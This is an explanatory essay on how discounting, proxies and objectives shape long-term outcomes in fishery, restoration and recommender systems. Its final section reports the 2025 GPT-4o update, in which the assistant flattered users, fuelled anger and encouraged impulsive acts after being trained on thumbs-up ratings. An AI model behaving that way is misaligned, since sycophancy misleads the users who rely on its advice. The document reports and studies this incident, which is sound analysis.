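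Whether extinction is optimal can also depend on the initial stock. Cropper, Weinstein and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Optimal Extinction of a Renewable Natural Resource*, studied harvests whose benefits are not proportional to the catch. With a discount rate above the species' growth potential, they found extinction optimal only when the stock was already small. Cropper (1988), in *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources*, considered species that cannot survive below some minimum number and found that, if the initial stock is small enough, extinction is the most profitable plan at any discount rate. A planner with a fixed rate and a fixed objective might therefore protect a healthy population and drive a depleted one of the same species to extinction. Lowering the rate would not save a stock that is already below the minimum. Saving it would require restocking, or placing a value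 on the living animals high enough to justify the cost of a rescue.

Because some losses are permanent, waiting can also be the better choice. Suppose a port authority asks an adviser whether to dredge a reef. Dredging now would gain 60. The reef's present value is 100 if a valuable fish spawns there and zero if not, and the two are equally likely. A survey will settle the question in ten years. The reef's average value is 50, so an adviser that compares this average with the gain of 60 recommends dredging now.

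Waiting is better. At a discount rate of 3%, dredging in ten years is worth about 45 today. The authority has a half chance of dredging then, because the survey found nothing, and a half chance of keeping a reef worth 100. The average is about 72, or 12 more than dredging now. Economists call this gain option value, and Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed it in 1974. It comes entirely from being able to act on the survey, so if nobody carries out the survey, the authority should dredge at once.

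An adviser that ranks a list of fixed plans can miss option value, because "wait, then decide" may not be on the list. A learned policy can in principle do better because it responds to what it observes each year. But it will learn to wait for information only if its simulator includes both the uncertainty and the observations that resolve it. Montealegre-Mora and his co-authors trained each of their programs on a single model of the ecosystem. They suggested training on many different models to reflect how little anyone knows about the true one, but left that for later work because it takes much more computing.

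### What learned quota policies find and leave out

Fisheries are a good test for learning programs because in simple cases mathematicians already know the best harvesting rule. When profit is proportional to the catch, the best rule is to fish only when the stock is above a target level, and then to take the whole surplus at once. Managers call this constant escapement, after the fish that escape the nets.

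The program in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Conservation Decisions* came close to this rule without access to the equations behind its simulated fishery. Over 100 simulated runs with random good and bad years, its total reward was indistinguishable from that of the optimal policy. It left extra fish in the water mostly because it set cautious quotas at very large stock sizes, which rarely occurred in the simulations.

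A near-optimal reward is a poor guide to how many fish are left. In Clark's fishery at 2%, a stock of 37.5 is worth about 156, while stocks of 30 and 45 are each worth 154. A program could therefore come within 1.5% of the best reward while keeping a fifth fewer fish than the optimum or a fifth more. Anyone who cares about the difference should check the stock as well as the reward.

The same program produced quotas for Argentine hake, using estimates of the real stock from 1986 to 2014. The hake declined steadily over that period, and catches fell only in proportion to the stock. The program would have set much lower quotas in most years and eventually closed the fishery. That is encouraging, although we can't know whether the hake would have recovered.

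*Pretty Darn Good Control* tests harder cases. It compares a learned policy with constant escapement and with a rule that takes the same fraction of the stock every year, each tuned to perform as well as possible. With one species, training reproduces constant escapement. With three interacting species, one of them harvested, all the rules do about equally well. The learned policy does better than the others when boats harvest two of the three species, and it still does better when the growth rate of one species halves over a century, a crude stand-in for climate change. In that last case, populations often crash under the traditional rules but rarely under the learned one. Taking a smaller fixed fraction also prevents most crashes, but it greatly reduces the catch.

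The objective behind these results is unusual because it includes conservation. The program scores points equal to the weight of fish caught, but if any of the three species falls to about a tenth of its natural level or less, the simulation ends with a penalty of 100/t, where t is the year. The penalty is 10 points for a crash in year 10, 1 point in year 100, and about half a point in year 199. One healthy species with the model's growth rate could yield at most 0.25 points a year, so the year-199 penalty equals about two years' catch of that species.

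An early crash also forfeits all the later catches. Near the end of the 200-year window, few catches remain to be lost and the penalty for a crash is smaller, so the objective gives less and less reason to protect a species, without anyone having to choose a discount rate. A constant penalty would have avoided part of this problem. The paper describes the discount factor mainly as a training aid that steers the program toward policies that produce rewards within a certain time, and training used the software's default values for every setting. In the simulation, fishing costs nothing and the price of fish never changes.

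Montealegre-Mora, Boettiger and colleagues (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Inform Harvest Control Rule Design in Complex Fishery Settings*, did without discounting altogether. They simulated walleye, a freshwater fish, in the lakes of Alberta for 1,000 years at a time and added up the yearly rewards. Most years produce ordinary numbers of young fish, but about one year in forty produces ten to thirty times as many. The researchers tried three rewards:

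- the total weight of the catch;
- the catch raised to the power 0.6, so that two years with a catch of 1 count as 2, but a year with 2 followed by a year with nothing counts as only 1.5;
- the weight of fish older than ten years, for anglers who want trophies.

For total catch, very different rules did almost equally well. A learned rule that used the average weight of the fish scored 249, a simple rule with carefully tuned limits scored 253, and the default precautionary rule recommended by the Canadian government scored 229, with typical variation of about 25 between runs. For trophy fishing, the learned rule scored 127 and the best other rule scored 96. Its strategy was to leave a large generation of young fish alone for about a decade and then catch as much as three-quarters of the vulnerable fish in a single year.

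This patience came from how the reward was defined, since all three objectives gave later years full weight. None of them assigns any value to fish left in the lake. But the near-tie on total catch makes it easier to add such a value, because when several rules produce practically the same yield, a manager can choose the one that does the least harm to the rest of the lake and lose little catch. This holds even where the law requires maximum yield, as it does for American fisheries.

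### Why scarce ecosystems gain value

The value of living fish probably won't stay constant over several decades. Factories can make more televisions as people get richer, but nobody can make another coral reef. As ecosystem services shrink and produced goods become more plentiful, the services become more valuable relative to the goods. This is called the relative scarcity effect, and Michael Hoel and Thomas Sterner brought it into the debate about discounting in 2007.

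Suppose the amount of bought goods that people would give up for one more unit of an ecosystem service is proportional to (C/E)^ξ, where C is consumption of goods and E is the supply of the service. If C grows at a yearly rate of g_C and E at g_E, the value of the service rises each year by

relative price change = ξ × (g_C − g_E)

ξ measures how quickly people's willingness to pay for nature rises with their income. It is low if bought goods substitute well for nature and high if the two are complements. *Accounting for the increasing benefits from scarce ecosystems* (Drupp, Hänsel and colleagues, 2024) proposes this formula as a standard rule for governments, with ξ set at 1. Studies of willingness to pay suggest 0.4 to 0.8, and some experts use values up to 2.

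A developer wants to drain a hectare of marsh whose services, such as cleaning the water, are worth £1,000 a year. Consumption grows by 2% a year, services of this kind shrink by 1% a year, and ξ is 1. The value of the marsh's services then rises by 3% a year and reaches about £4,380 a year in fifty years. Discounted at 2%, that year's services are worth about £1,630 today, more than this year's £1,000. Without the 3% annual rise, they would be worth about £372.

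An analyst can get nearly the same result by leaving the £1,000 unchanged and giving the services a discount rate of their own:

rate for services = ρ − ξ × (g_C − g_E) = 2% − 3% = −1%

A negative rate reflects the expectation that a unit of marsh will do more good when there is less of it and people have plenty of everything else. It doesn't require believing that later people matter more. Drupp and his co-authors prefer to adjust the yearly values, because separate discount rates are harder to follow and would also require changing the ordinary rate. An AI adviser has to use one method or the other. If it raised the value by 3% a year and also discounted at −1%, it would count the same scarcity twice.

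The effect is large even if nature's services stay constant. With consumption growing at 2%, ξ at 1 and a discount rate of 2%, the growth in value and the discounting cancel out. A century of services then counts as 100 years' worth, compared with about 43 without the adjustment. Drupp and colleagues report this as an increase of 131%. If the services decline as fast as the world's forests, the increase is more than 140%. If they decline as fast as the animal populations tracked by the Living Planet Index, it is more than 1,200%.

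Fast economic growth now has a much smaller effect on what nature is worth. With services shrinking by 1% a year and ξ at 1, the growth in the two AI forecasts raises the value of services by 3.1% or 5.1% a year, which leaves discount rates for services of about zero and 0.5%. An adviser that updated its discount rate for faster growth but kept the marsh's value at £1,000 would badly undervalue it.

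A rising price also changes the best size for a fish stock. If the net price rises by 3% a year, the owner of Clark's fishery with a discount rate of 5% should keep a stock of 37.5, the same as with a discount rate of 2% and a constant price. The price of a particular fish may not rise like that, since farmed fish may be a good substitute.

### Losses that no price makes up for

One objection is that some things in nature have no substitute at any price. A rule for raising prices still assumes that enough money would compensate people for losing them.

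Part of the objection fits inside the formula, because the value of ξ determines which losses people can make up with goods. Suppose goods and ecosystem services matter equally to begin with, and ask how much extra consumption would leave people as well off after a loss:

| ξ | To make up for losing half the services | To make up for losing all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% more | 300% more |
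| 1 | 100% more | impossible |
| 2 | impossible | impossible |

The choice between 0.5 and 2 for ξ therefore determines whether more goods could compensate a society for losing half of its living environment. Goods can offset a larger loss if nature has less weight at the start. With a tenth of the weight on services and ξ at 2, they can compensate for losing up to about 90% of the services, but not for any loss beyond that.

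The evidence for values of ξ below 1 comes from what people will pay for small changes, such as slightly cleaner water or one more park, so it is weak support for any claim about total loss. A planner can apply a ξ of 0.5 to a small marsh roughly as the studies intended, but applying it to the last rainforest would be a guess.

No value of ξ can capture the rest of the objection. Someone may think it wrong to wipe out a species even if everybody would be content with the compensation, or may belong to a community whose burial ground is not for sale. Drupp and his co-authors accept that nature has value beyond its benefits to people and that pricing it raises philosophical problems. They defend pricing on practical grounds. When an analysis contains no price for something, officials often treat it as worth nothing, and the marsh gets drained anyway. That is a good reason to put a price on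 the marsh. But for a loss that nobody could reverse or replace, a floor that no gain can override expresses the objection better than a very high price, which the gains from a large enough project could still exceed.

### CAPTAIN, a planner for restoring forests

Planners for restoration have to compare kinds of benefit that no market puts on one scale. CAPTAIN is a program that chooses which areas of damaged land to restore. Silvestro, Goria and colleagues (2026), in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Optimize Ecological Restoration for Climate and Biodiversity*, extended it to pursue several goals at once. (Four of them co-founded a company, Captain Technologies.)

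The program divides a region into square cells. For each one it receives 16 facts, including how disturbed the cell is, how much more carbon it could hold, how many threatened species live there and what restoring it would cost. A small neural network ranks the cells, and the program restores the top ones. In the simulations it restored 100 cells per step for 30 steps, about 30% of the land, to match an international target for 2030. Plants then spread and multiply in the restored cells. Training adjusts the network to increase the total of

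reward = w_C × carbon + w_X × biodiversity + w_ε × budget

The budget part is higher when restoration costs less. Its weight was always 0.5, and carbon and biodiversity shared the other 0.5:

| Policy | Carbon weight | Biodiversity weight | Budget weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The biodiversity part applies a second set of weights, multiplying the share of each species' population living in restored cells by 1 if the species is of least concern, 8 if near threatened, 16 if vulnerable, 32 if endangered and 64 if critically endangered. Bringing 30% of a critically endangered plant's population into restored land adds 0.1587 to the reward, compared with 0.0025 for a common plant. If a species goes from vulnerable to critically endangered, its weight quadruples. This resembles the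 relative scarcity effect, except that the weights depend only on how threatened a species is and do not rise as people get richer.

#### Its horizon

CAPTAIN's equations contain no discount factor, so everything within the 30 steps counts in full, but anything later is excluded. Silvestro and his co-authors suggest that a step could be a year, though they call the time labels in their simulations arbitrary.

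If each step is a year, the 30-year horizon is short for a forest. The paper points out that the giant timber trees of the genus *Cariniana* take decades to mature. The model doesn't track the age of trees, so its forest may store carbon faster than a real one would. In a more realistic model, some of that carbon would be stored after year 30 and wouldn't count unless someone also extended the horizon. However, the network doesn't receive the date, so it can't plan a special last year like the final harvest in the 33-year fishing plan.

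The reward also treats the timing of biodiversity and carbon gains differently. The biodiversity part scores the state of the land at every step, so a population that is safe from the first step counts thirty times, and one that becomes safe in the last step counts once. The carbon part seems meant to score only each step's new gain, in which case a tonne captured early counts no more than a tonne captured late. This may be sensible, since a species benefits from every year of safety, but it is a choice about timing that a reader who looked only for a discount rate would miss.

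#### The trade-offs it measured

The researchers ran the five policies in 100 simulations of the region used for training. Each simulation had 500 species and its own random pattern of species, disturbance and costs. Stored carbon grew by 24% on average under Policy 1, which ignores biodiversity, and by just over 11% under Policy 5, which ignores carbon. Extinction risk fell for 30% of species under Policy 1 and for 71% to 76% under the other four. So a biodiversity weight of 0.1 reduced extinction risk for almost as many species as a weight of 0.5. The total cost of restoration varied by 4% to 17% between policies. In a separate test on 100 randomly chosen regions, the general trends were similar, but the changes in extinction risk were less consistent.

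They then applied three of the policies to the Atlantic Forest of South America, with data on about 3,800 species of trees and shrubs. They ran each policy 30 times to allow for missing data, which gives the ranges below:

| | Policy 1 (carbon) | Policy 3 (both) | Policy 5 (biodiversity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon captured, tonnes per hectare | 69–70 | 54–59 | 30–37 |
| Species left with no protection | 42–55 | 3–16 | 2–8 |
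| Endangered or critically endangered species still at that level of risk | 15–38 | 0–4 | 0–1 |

At the midpoint of each range, moving from Policy 1 to Policy 3 gives up about 13 tonnes of carbon per hectare and protects about 39 more species, or a third of a tonne per species. Moving from Policy 3 to Policy 5 gives up another 23 tonnes and protects four or five more species, or about 5 tonnes per species. Policy 3 also costs 16% less than Policy 5 and about 1% less than Policy 1.

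These figures are strong evidence against ignoring biodiversity completely. They can't show that equal weights are right, because someone still has to decide whether a species is worth a third of a tonne of carbon per hectare, 5 tonnes, or more than any amount. That decision affects which land is chosen, since only 34.5% of the land chosen under Policy 1 was also chosen under Policy 5.

Planners who rely on carbon markets currently make the choice by default. Silvestro and his co-authors set a carbon price at which Policy 1 exactly covered its costs in the simulations. At that price, Policy 2 lost about 10% and Policy 5 about 50%, because nobody paid for the species. They then added a biodiversity credit, which pays for each species that stops being threatened. When this credit was worth the same as a carbon credit, Policy 2 made a profit of over 10%. The units are arbitrary, so the prices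 can't be used in Brazil, but the simulations show how a planner paid only for carbon would neglect species that are cheap to save.

The Atlantic Forest study is a proof of concept. Its costs are estimated from travel times, elevation and crop values, and many of the species' growth rates and sensitivities are drawn at random. When the researchers added errors to the carbon and cost data, the overlap between areas chosen in different runs fell to as little as 51%. The model also assumes that restoration immediately removes all disturbance from a cell, and it doesn't account for who lives on the land or what they want from it. Silvestro and colleagues suggest that Indigenous and local communities could restrict the list of available sites before the program ranks them, and are working on this.

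## A user's later welfare against what the user picks now

Users can tell a feed or an assistant what they want, while a planner acting for trees or future people cannot ask them. But the same user may give different answers at noon and at midnight.

### A preference that flips at the last moment

Suppose someone considers at noon whether to watch an extra hour of videos that night. The hour would bring 6 units of enjoyment and take away 10 the next day through tiredness. This person gives full weight to the present and half weight to everything later. At noon both effects are still to come, so the enjoyment counts as 3 and the tiredness as 5, and the person plans to sleep. At eleven at night the enjoyment is immediate and counts as 6, while the tiredness still counts as 5, so the person watches.

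Economists call this present bias, which means preferring the sooner option when it is immediate but rejecting it when both options are distant. The usual model multiplies the value of everything that isn't immediate by a factor β. Here, the person abandons the plan to sleep if β is below 0.6, because the night's enjoyment of 6 then exceeds 10β. At a β of 0.7, the person would go to bed as planned.

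Impatience alone doesn't cause such a reversal. Someone who discounts at a constant rate shrinks both effects by the same proportion for each extra day of delay, so if they would watch at eleven, they would also have planned a week earlier to watch. Whether it is rational to discount one's later life this way is a separate question. Present bias gives an adviser a different reason to hesitate, because the person's own judgements conflict. A platform that records only the viewing at eleven can't distinguish a present-biased person from a consistently impatient one.

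Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, cite a study of the DVD rental service Quickflix that found a mismatch between the films customers queued and the order in which they watched them. They add that one of them ordered *Lawrence of Arabia*, which runs for nearly four hours, returned it unwatched four months later, and finally saw it on a 15-hour flight.

A reversal isn't always a bias, though. Someone who has had a dreadful afternoon may have good reason to drop a plan made at noon.

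### How maximising engagement can lower welfare

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a platform whose only goal is to make its users happy. The platform mistakenly treats longer sessions as a sign of happier users.

Each user in the model has a considered preference and an impulse. The considered preference decides whether to open the app at all, and it takes the impulse into account. Each item is worth v on average while the user is still interested, and takes up time worth W elsewhere. After each item there is a probability q that the interest continues. Once it ends, further items are worth nothing, but the user may not leave straight away. With probability p, an item triggers the impulse to see one more, and the considered preference gets no say. The paper's term for p is moreishness. For someone who opens the app,

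expected welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

The first term in each line covers the items the user wanted, and the second covers the items seen after that. Suppose v is 1.5, W is 1 and q is 0.9, and the platform tries out more and more moreish content:

| Moreishness (p) | Items wanted | Items not wanted | Session length | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
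| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 10 | 3 | 13 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 5 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 (user stays away) | 0 |

Each step down to the fourth row lengthens the session, so it looks like an improvement to the platform. The fourth row has the longest session, but it leaves the user no better off than if they had never opened the app. At the next step the user quits altogether, without any warning in the session data. Kleinberg and his co-authors prove that this pattern holds generally when only moreishness changes.

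A session of 15 items isn't necessarily bad for the user. If the platform had instead found content that held people's interest longer, with q at about 0.933 and no moreishness, the session would also last 15 items and welfare would be 7.5. The platform can't use session length to distinguish the two cases. An altruistic outsider who built a browser plug-in to re-rank the feed by engagement would have the same problem.

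Moreishness is not always harmful, since gripping content is often better. Suppose v rises by 0.4 times p. Welfare then climbs from 5 to 6 as p goes from 0 to 0.5, so maximising engagement is good for the user over that range. Welfare falls after that, reaching zero at a p of about 0.90, where sessions last nearly 19 items.

In the model, users decide whether to open the app by their considered preference, so a return visit shows that they expect it to be worth at least as much as staying away. It doesn't show how much the visit is worth, because users return in every row of the table except the last, whether the visit is worth 5 or almost nothing. If people open the app by reflex, a return visit doesn't even show that they expect it to be worth as much as staying away.

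Anwar and his co-authors look at what people choose rather than how long they stay, which suits services such as Netflix and YouTube better than a feed of short posts. Each option has an enrichment value, which is what the user really gets from it, and a temptation value. People choose by a weighted mix of the two. In an invented case, a user puts a weight of 0.4 on enrichment and 0.6 on temptation:

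| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long documentary | 8 | 1 | 3.8 |
| Good drama | 5 | 6 | 5.6 |
| Celebrity clips | 1 | 9 | 5.8 |
| Scrolling in another app | 1 | 7 | 4.6 |
| Studying for an exam | 9 | 2 | 4.8 |

If the user's alternative is another app, recommending only the documentary fails because the user ignores it and scrolls the other app. If the service recommends the drama instead, the user watches it and gets a later welfare of 5. Adding the clips to the list reduces this to 1 because the user picks them over the drama. When the alternative is studying, recommending the drama does harm because the student watches it instead of doing something worth 9. The service should then recommend nothing, or only the documentary, which the student will ignore.

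If the recommender knows all these values and how often each outside alternative comes up, its best strategy is to recommend, in each round, the item with the highest expected enrichment after accounting for what the user will actually choose. The method beat rivals in simulations and on MovieLens, a collection of film ratings. Those ratings can reasonably test whether it predicts what people will say they valued, but they don't include data on users' later welfare.

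Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, propose that a system recommend an outing only if the user will probably end up better off after accounting for the burden of travel, and otherwise recommend nothing. Suppose a restaurant across town has an expected benefit of 10 and a travel burden of 8, a nearby café has an expected benefit of 6 and a travel burden of 1, and each benefit has a standard deviation of 4. The chance that the benefit exceeds the burden is about 69% for the restaurant and 89% for the café, so with a threshold of 80%, the system may recommend only the café. Uğurel and Yabe tested the rule on simulated travellers because nobody can observe what a real user would have experienced without the recommendation.

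### What counts as evidence of a considered preference

All of this assumes that the considered preference is the one to serve. Kleinberg and colleagues call it the person's "actual" preference, but acknowledge that the person could also be said to have two inconsistent sets of preferences. A critic can object that a company should not decide which set is real, partly because it earns money from the result. People's considered answers may also reflect how they would like to appear, as a queue full of worthy films often does, and a silly evening may have been exactly what someone needed.

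Ranking by clicks is also open to the objection, because it favors what a user picks at midnight over what the same user would prefer at noon. But a click is a choice the user actually made, whereas a system has to infer a considered preference and can get it wrong without the user noticing. The case for overriding a choice therefore depends on how good the evidence is for the inferred preference.

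Ratings are the easiest evidence to collect. Anwar and colleagues assume that people put more weight on enrichment when they rate something than when they choose it, because rating takes more reflection. This is plausible, but their method depends on it. If a user gives documentaries five stars out of vanity, the method would classify the things they enjoy as temptations.

A preference is stronger evidence of a user's welfare when the user holds it both before and after the choice. Suppose someone plans at noon to sleep at eleven, watches videos instead, and wishes the next morning that they had slept. Only the choice at eleven conflicts with the plan, and by morning the person has experienced both the videos and the tiredness. Actions that take effort or money are stronger evidence still, because a person who sets a time limit, deletes an app or pays for software that blocks it is doing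 more than stating an opinion that sounds good.

Experiments can show that a whole group's choices are a poor guide to its welfare. Kleinberg and his co-authors cite studies in which researchers induced people to stay off social media. Those people seemed no less happy, and some seemed happier. Such averages don't identify which users would be better off using social media less.

The more a system interferes with what a user picks, the more evidence it should need. Reordering a feed according to a setting the user chose needs hardly any justification, while hiding something the user has just asked for needs a great deal. Kleinberg and his co-authors compare a platform to a host whose guest keeps eating crisps. The guest may want the bowl moved but would welcome more salad, so the host has to learn about each food and each guest. The obvious way to learn is to ask the guest, and a platform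 can ask its users too.

Some people regret how seldom they relax, so a system meant to serve users' considered preferences should sometimes replace education with entertainment. If it only ever does the reverse, it is probably serving its designers' preferences.

### When an early sign can stand in for a late outcome

Netflix and Pinterest train their systems on proxy measures, which they can observe early and use in place of outcomes that take longer to appear. Doctors similarly use blood pressure to judge drugs meant to prevent heart attacks.

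A valid proxy must capture the whole effect of the change under test, not just predict the outcome. Once we know the proxy, whether someone got the old version or the new one should give no further information about the outcome. The statistician Ross Prentice set out this condition for clinical trials in 1989.

Suppose half the people who hear two episodes of a podcast in the first week are still listening after two months, compared with 10% of everybody else. If 20% of people reach two episodes, 18% of all listeners will still be listening. The company then makes the second episode play automatically, and 40% reach it. Using the second episode as a proxy, the company would now predict that 26% will still be listening. But if the extra people heard it only because they didn't press stop, they will drop out at the same rate as people who never reach it, and the true figure will stay at 18%.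 Hearing two episodes is then a weaker sign of a listening habit than it was before the change.

A company can discover this only by running some experiments long enough to observe both the proxy and the outcome, and repeating the check for new kinds of change. Even then, it has tested the proxy only against the outcome it chose. If that outcome is retention, the company still hasn't tested whether retention is linked to welfare.

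### Sixty days of podcasts at Spotify

*Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (Maystre, Russo and Zhao, 2024) describes how Spotify stopped basing its podcast recommendations on a user's immediate response alone. Spotify kept its predictions of that response and added "stickiness models", which predict how strong a listening habit a user will form with a given show. The value of a recommendation then depends on how the user will respond now, how that response changes their history with the show, and how much later listening the changed history should bring.

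In an invented example, a user has a 20% chance of trying a comedy show, which would add one hour of listening over the next 60 days, and a 10% chance of trying a history show, which would add five. A system that maximises first plays recommends the comedy, while one that maximises listening recommends the history show, because its expected gain is 0.5 hours rather than 0.2. Maystre and his co-authors found that the shows people are most likely to try are often not the ones they stick with.

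In one randomized experiment, the new method raised the listening time attributable to recommendations by 81% over 60 days among the users it affected. Total listening may have risen much less, because some of those hours may have replaced other listening. A larger experiment found improvements across the whole app.

Noise makes long horizons difficult to use. The paper compares judging one recommendation by everything a user does in the next two months to measuring the effect of a single unhealthy meal on lifetime health. Following only the user's history with the recommended show reduced the data needed by a factor of up to 120,000. Earlier research mostly used shorter horizons. Two systems the paper mentions used discount factors of 0.4 and 0.9 per recommendation, which give effective horizons of fewer than two recommendations and ten recommendations, respectively.

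*Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) deals with shows too new to have a 60-day record. If Spotify waited for the full outcome, it would recommend new shows for two months without outcome data. Judging them by their first two days would be faster but often misleading, because by then a weekly show has had almost no chance to bring anybody back, while a heavily promoted show that people try once and abandon looks like a success.

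Their method uses each day's listening as it arrives. It learns from the complete histories of older shows how well early listening predicts the 60-day result, and it tracks the remaining uncertainty in each prediction. Suppose similar shows get an average of 6 days of listening, with a standard deviation of 2, and a new show's first week suggests 9, also with a standard deviation of 2. The estimate moves halfway, to 7.5, with a standard deviation of about 1.4. If the alternative is an established show that reliably gets 8, the algorithm draws a random value from each show's estimate and recommends the show with the higher value. It recommends the new show a little over a third of the time, so Spotify keeps learning about it. In experiments with podcast data, this method did better than relying on short-term proxies or on the delayed outcome alone. The results of a large experiment on Spotify's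 users also favoured it, and the company now uses the idea in production.

Sixty days of listening is a better measure of welfare than a first play, because a habit consists of many separate decisions to return, and users probably think about some of them. Maystre and his co-authors describe their aim as long-term satisfaction, which they expect listening habits to bring. But they measured listening, which, like any retention figure, doesn't show whether users return because they value the content or out of habit.

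### How Pinterest chose its early signs

Wang and colleagues searched more systematically for early signs of retention at Pinterest, the image-sharing service. They studied people who had been active at most one day a week for two weeks. About 4% then became active at least three days a week for the next two weeks, and the researchers examined what those people had done the day before the change. They built about a thousand candidate signs from 174 measures of behaviour. Given one person who became a regular user and one who didn't, their model would identify the regular user 65% to 70% of the time.

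Some apparently good signs turned out to be bad ones. Clicking a lot and sampling many topics both seemed to predict regular use. Once the researchers counted actions per image shown, and compared them with each person's own recent habits, both predicted less of it. Saving images, following a chain of related images and exploring several topics in depth remained good signs. Pinterest built three additions to its ranking from this work, and tested them on its home feed:

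| Addition | Sessions with a meaningful action | Total time spent | Other effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for deeper sessions | +0.36% | +0.10% | weekly users up 0.1% |
| Penalty for images opened and quickly abandoned | +0.16% | +0.35% | fewer hidden and reported images |
| Reward for engaging with a new interest | +0.10% | +0.15% | 0.18% more weekly users with two or more interests |

These are small percentages of a very large number of users. The tests lasted about a month, compared with Spotify's 60 days.

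The penalty shows how a proxy can fail for one group while the average improves. Pinterest's first version counted any image abandoned within a second as a disappointment. Overall home feed figures rose, but longer measurement showed retention trending down among less active users. Half a second was a better threshold for that group, and the trend turned positive after Pinterest made the change.

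Wang and his co-authors argue that deeper actions lead to longer sessions, and longer sessions to a faster return. The median return time was about 2.2 hours shorter for people whose sessions passed five minutes. They acknowledge that this association doesn't prove cause. In the model with moreish content, a longer session can also mean that the user has lost control of when to stop. Pinterest counts a session as "successful" if it includes a save, a search, a click or something similar, so the term describes activity. The fall in hidden and reported images is encouraging, and it is the result closest to a judgement by the users themselves. The other results show only that people used Pinterest slightly more, and the company would have to ask them whether the extra time was well spent.

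### A six-month trial on Facebook, X and Reddit

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge did ask people how they were. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, recruited Americans who used social media on desktop computers and had them install a browser extension. It intercepted their Facebook, X and Reddit feeds and sent the posts to the researchers' server, which returned an altered selection. The trial ran from September 2024 to February 2025, through a presidential election. The researchers randomly assigned 9,386 people either to a control group with unaltered feeds or to one of five algorithms:

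- Uprank Bridging moved up posts and comments that a classifier rated as compassionate, curious or well reasoned.
- Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic also moved down insults, attacks on identity and moral outrage.
- Challenging Stereotypes replaced some political posts with ones that defied expectations of Democrats or Republicans.
- Diverse Approval replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both sides to value.
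- Add News inserted stories from 95 reliable outlets across the political spectrum.

With all five combined, polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations on an index of how people feel about the other party compared with their own. On a 100-point scale of warmth, the gap between the parties narrowed by about 1.5 points from an average of about 40. That gap has widened by about 0.6 points a year in recent decades, so the effect would undo about two and a half years of the trend. The effect is small and not very certain. The change in the index was statistically significant at the usual 5% level, but the 1.5-point change was significant only at the 10% level, and polarisation was one of ten main outcomes. Two similar experiments found reductions of 2.1 and 0.96 points, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

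The effect on use differed by platform:

| Active minutes a day | Facebook | X | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average use | about 5.6 | about 3.0 | about 1.8 |
| Reported effect, all algorithms combined | −0.37 | +0.32 | −0.20 |
| Simple average of the five separate effects | −0.29 | +0.13 | −0.12 |

The combined effects in the middle row are almost identical to those the paper gives for the two Uprank Bridging algorithms alone, so they may not cover all five. The simple averages have the same signs but are smaller. Diverse Approval reduced time on X by half a minute a day, while the other four algorithms increased it. On either set of figures, a platform could apparently adopt some of these changes without losing much use, and X might even gain. This suggests that existing feeds aren't perfectly tuned for engagement, so improving a feed for users doesn't always have to hurt the company.

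The researchers measured well-being with five standard World Health Organization questions about feeling cheerful, calm, active, rested and interested in daily life. The combined effect was −0.003 standard deviations, with a margin of error from about −0.04 to +0.03. This is fairly good evidence against a large average effect from these particular changes. It is weak evidence of what a platform could achieve by changing every feed, because the extension altered only desktop browsing, about eight minutes a day on average, and most people use social media mainly on their phones. The final survey came three to four months after the algorithms started, and 3,739 people answered it.

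The participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations on an index covering learning something useful, meaningful connections and upsetting content. The Add News and Challenging Stereotypes algorithms accounted for most of the difference. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* suggests that more news about the other side may just be depressing, and notes that the organisers had little chance to test the algorithms on users beforehand.

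Add News produced the largest fall in polarisation and the largest fall in reported experience. If people are no happier and enjoy the feed a little less, the main benefit goes to everybody who lives with the country's politics. Nobody can defend that trade as what users would want on reflection unless the users say they want it. A platform that makes the trade is asking users to accept a slightly less enjoyable feed for other people's sake, and it should tell them so.

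### Assistants that please on the spot

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the assistant became noticeably more flattering. It also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and hadn't fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

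A second account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Before release, the standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, a decision it later called a mistake.

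Users usually give a thumbs-up before they have acted on the advice, like the misled shoppers in the study by Liang and colleagues. On Anwar's assumption, a thumbs-up should still reflect considered value better than a click does, because it is a rating, but reflection can't improve the rating much when users don't yet know how the advice turned out.

Both OpenAI and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, have since published rules that mention users' long-term interests. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec tell the assistant not to flatter users or simply agree with them. If a conversation seems to conflict with the user's broader, long-term goals, the assistant should point this out respectfully and then accept the user's decision. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, asks Claude to give appropriate weight to a user's long-term flourishing as well as their immediate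 interests. It accepts reliance that the user would endorse on reflection and warns against paternalism and moralising.

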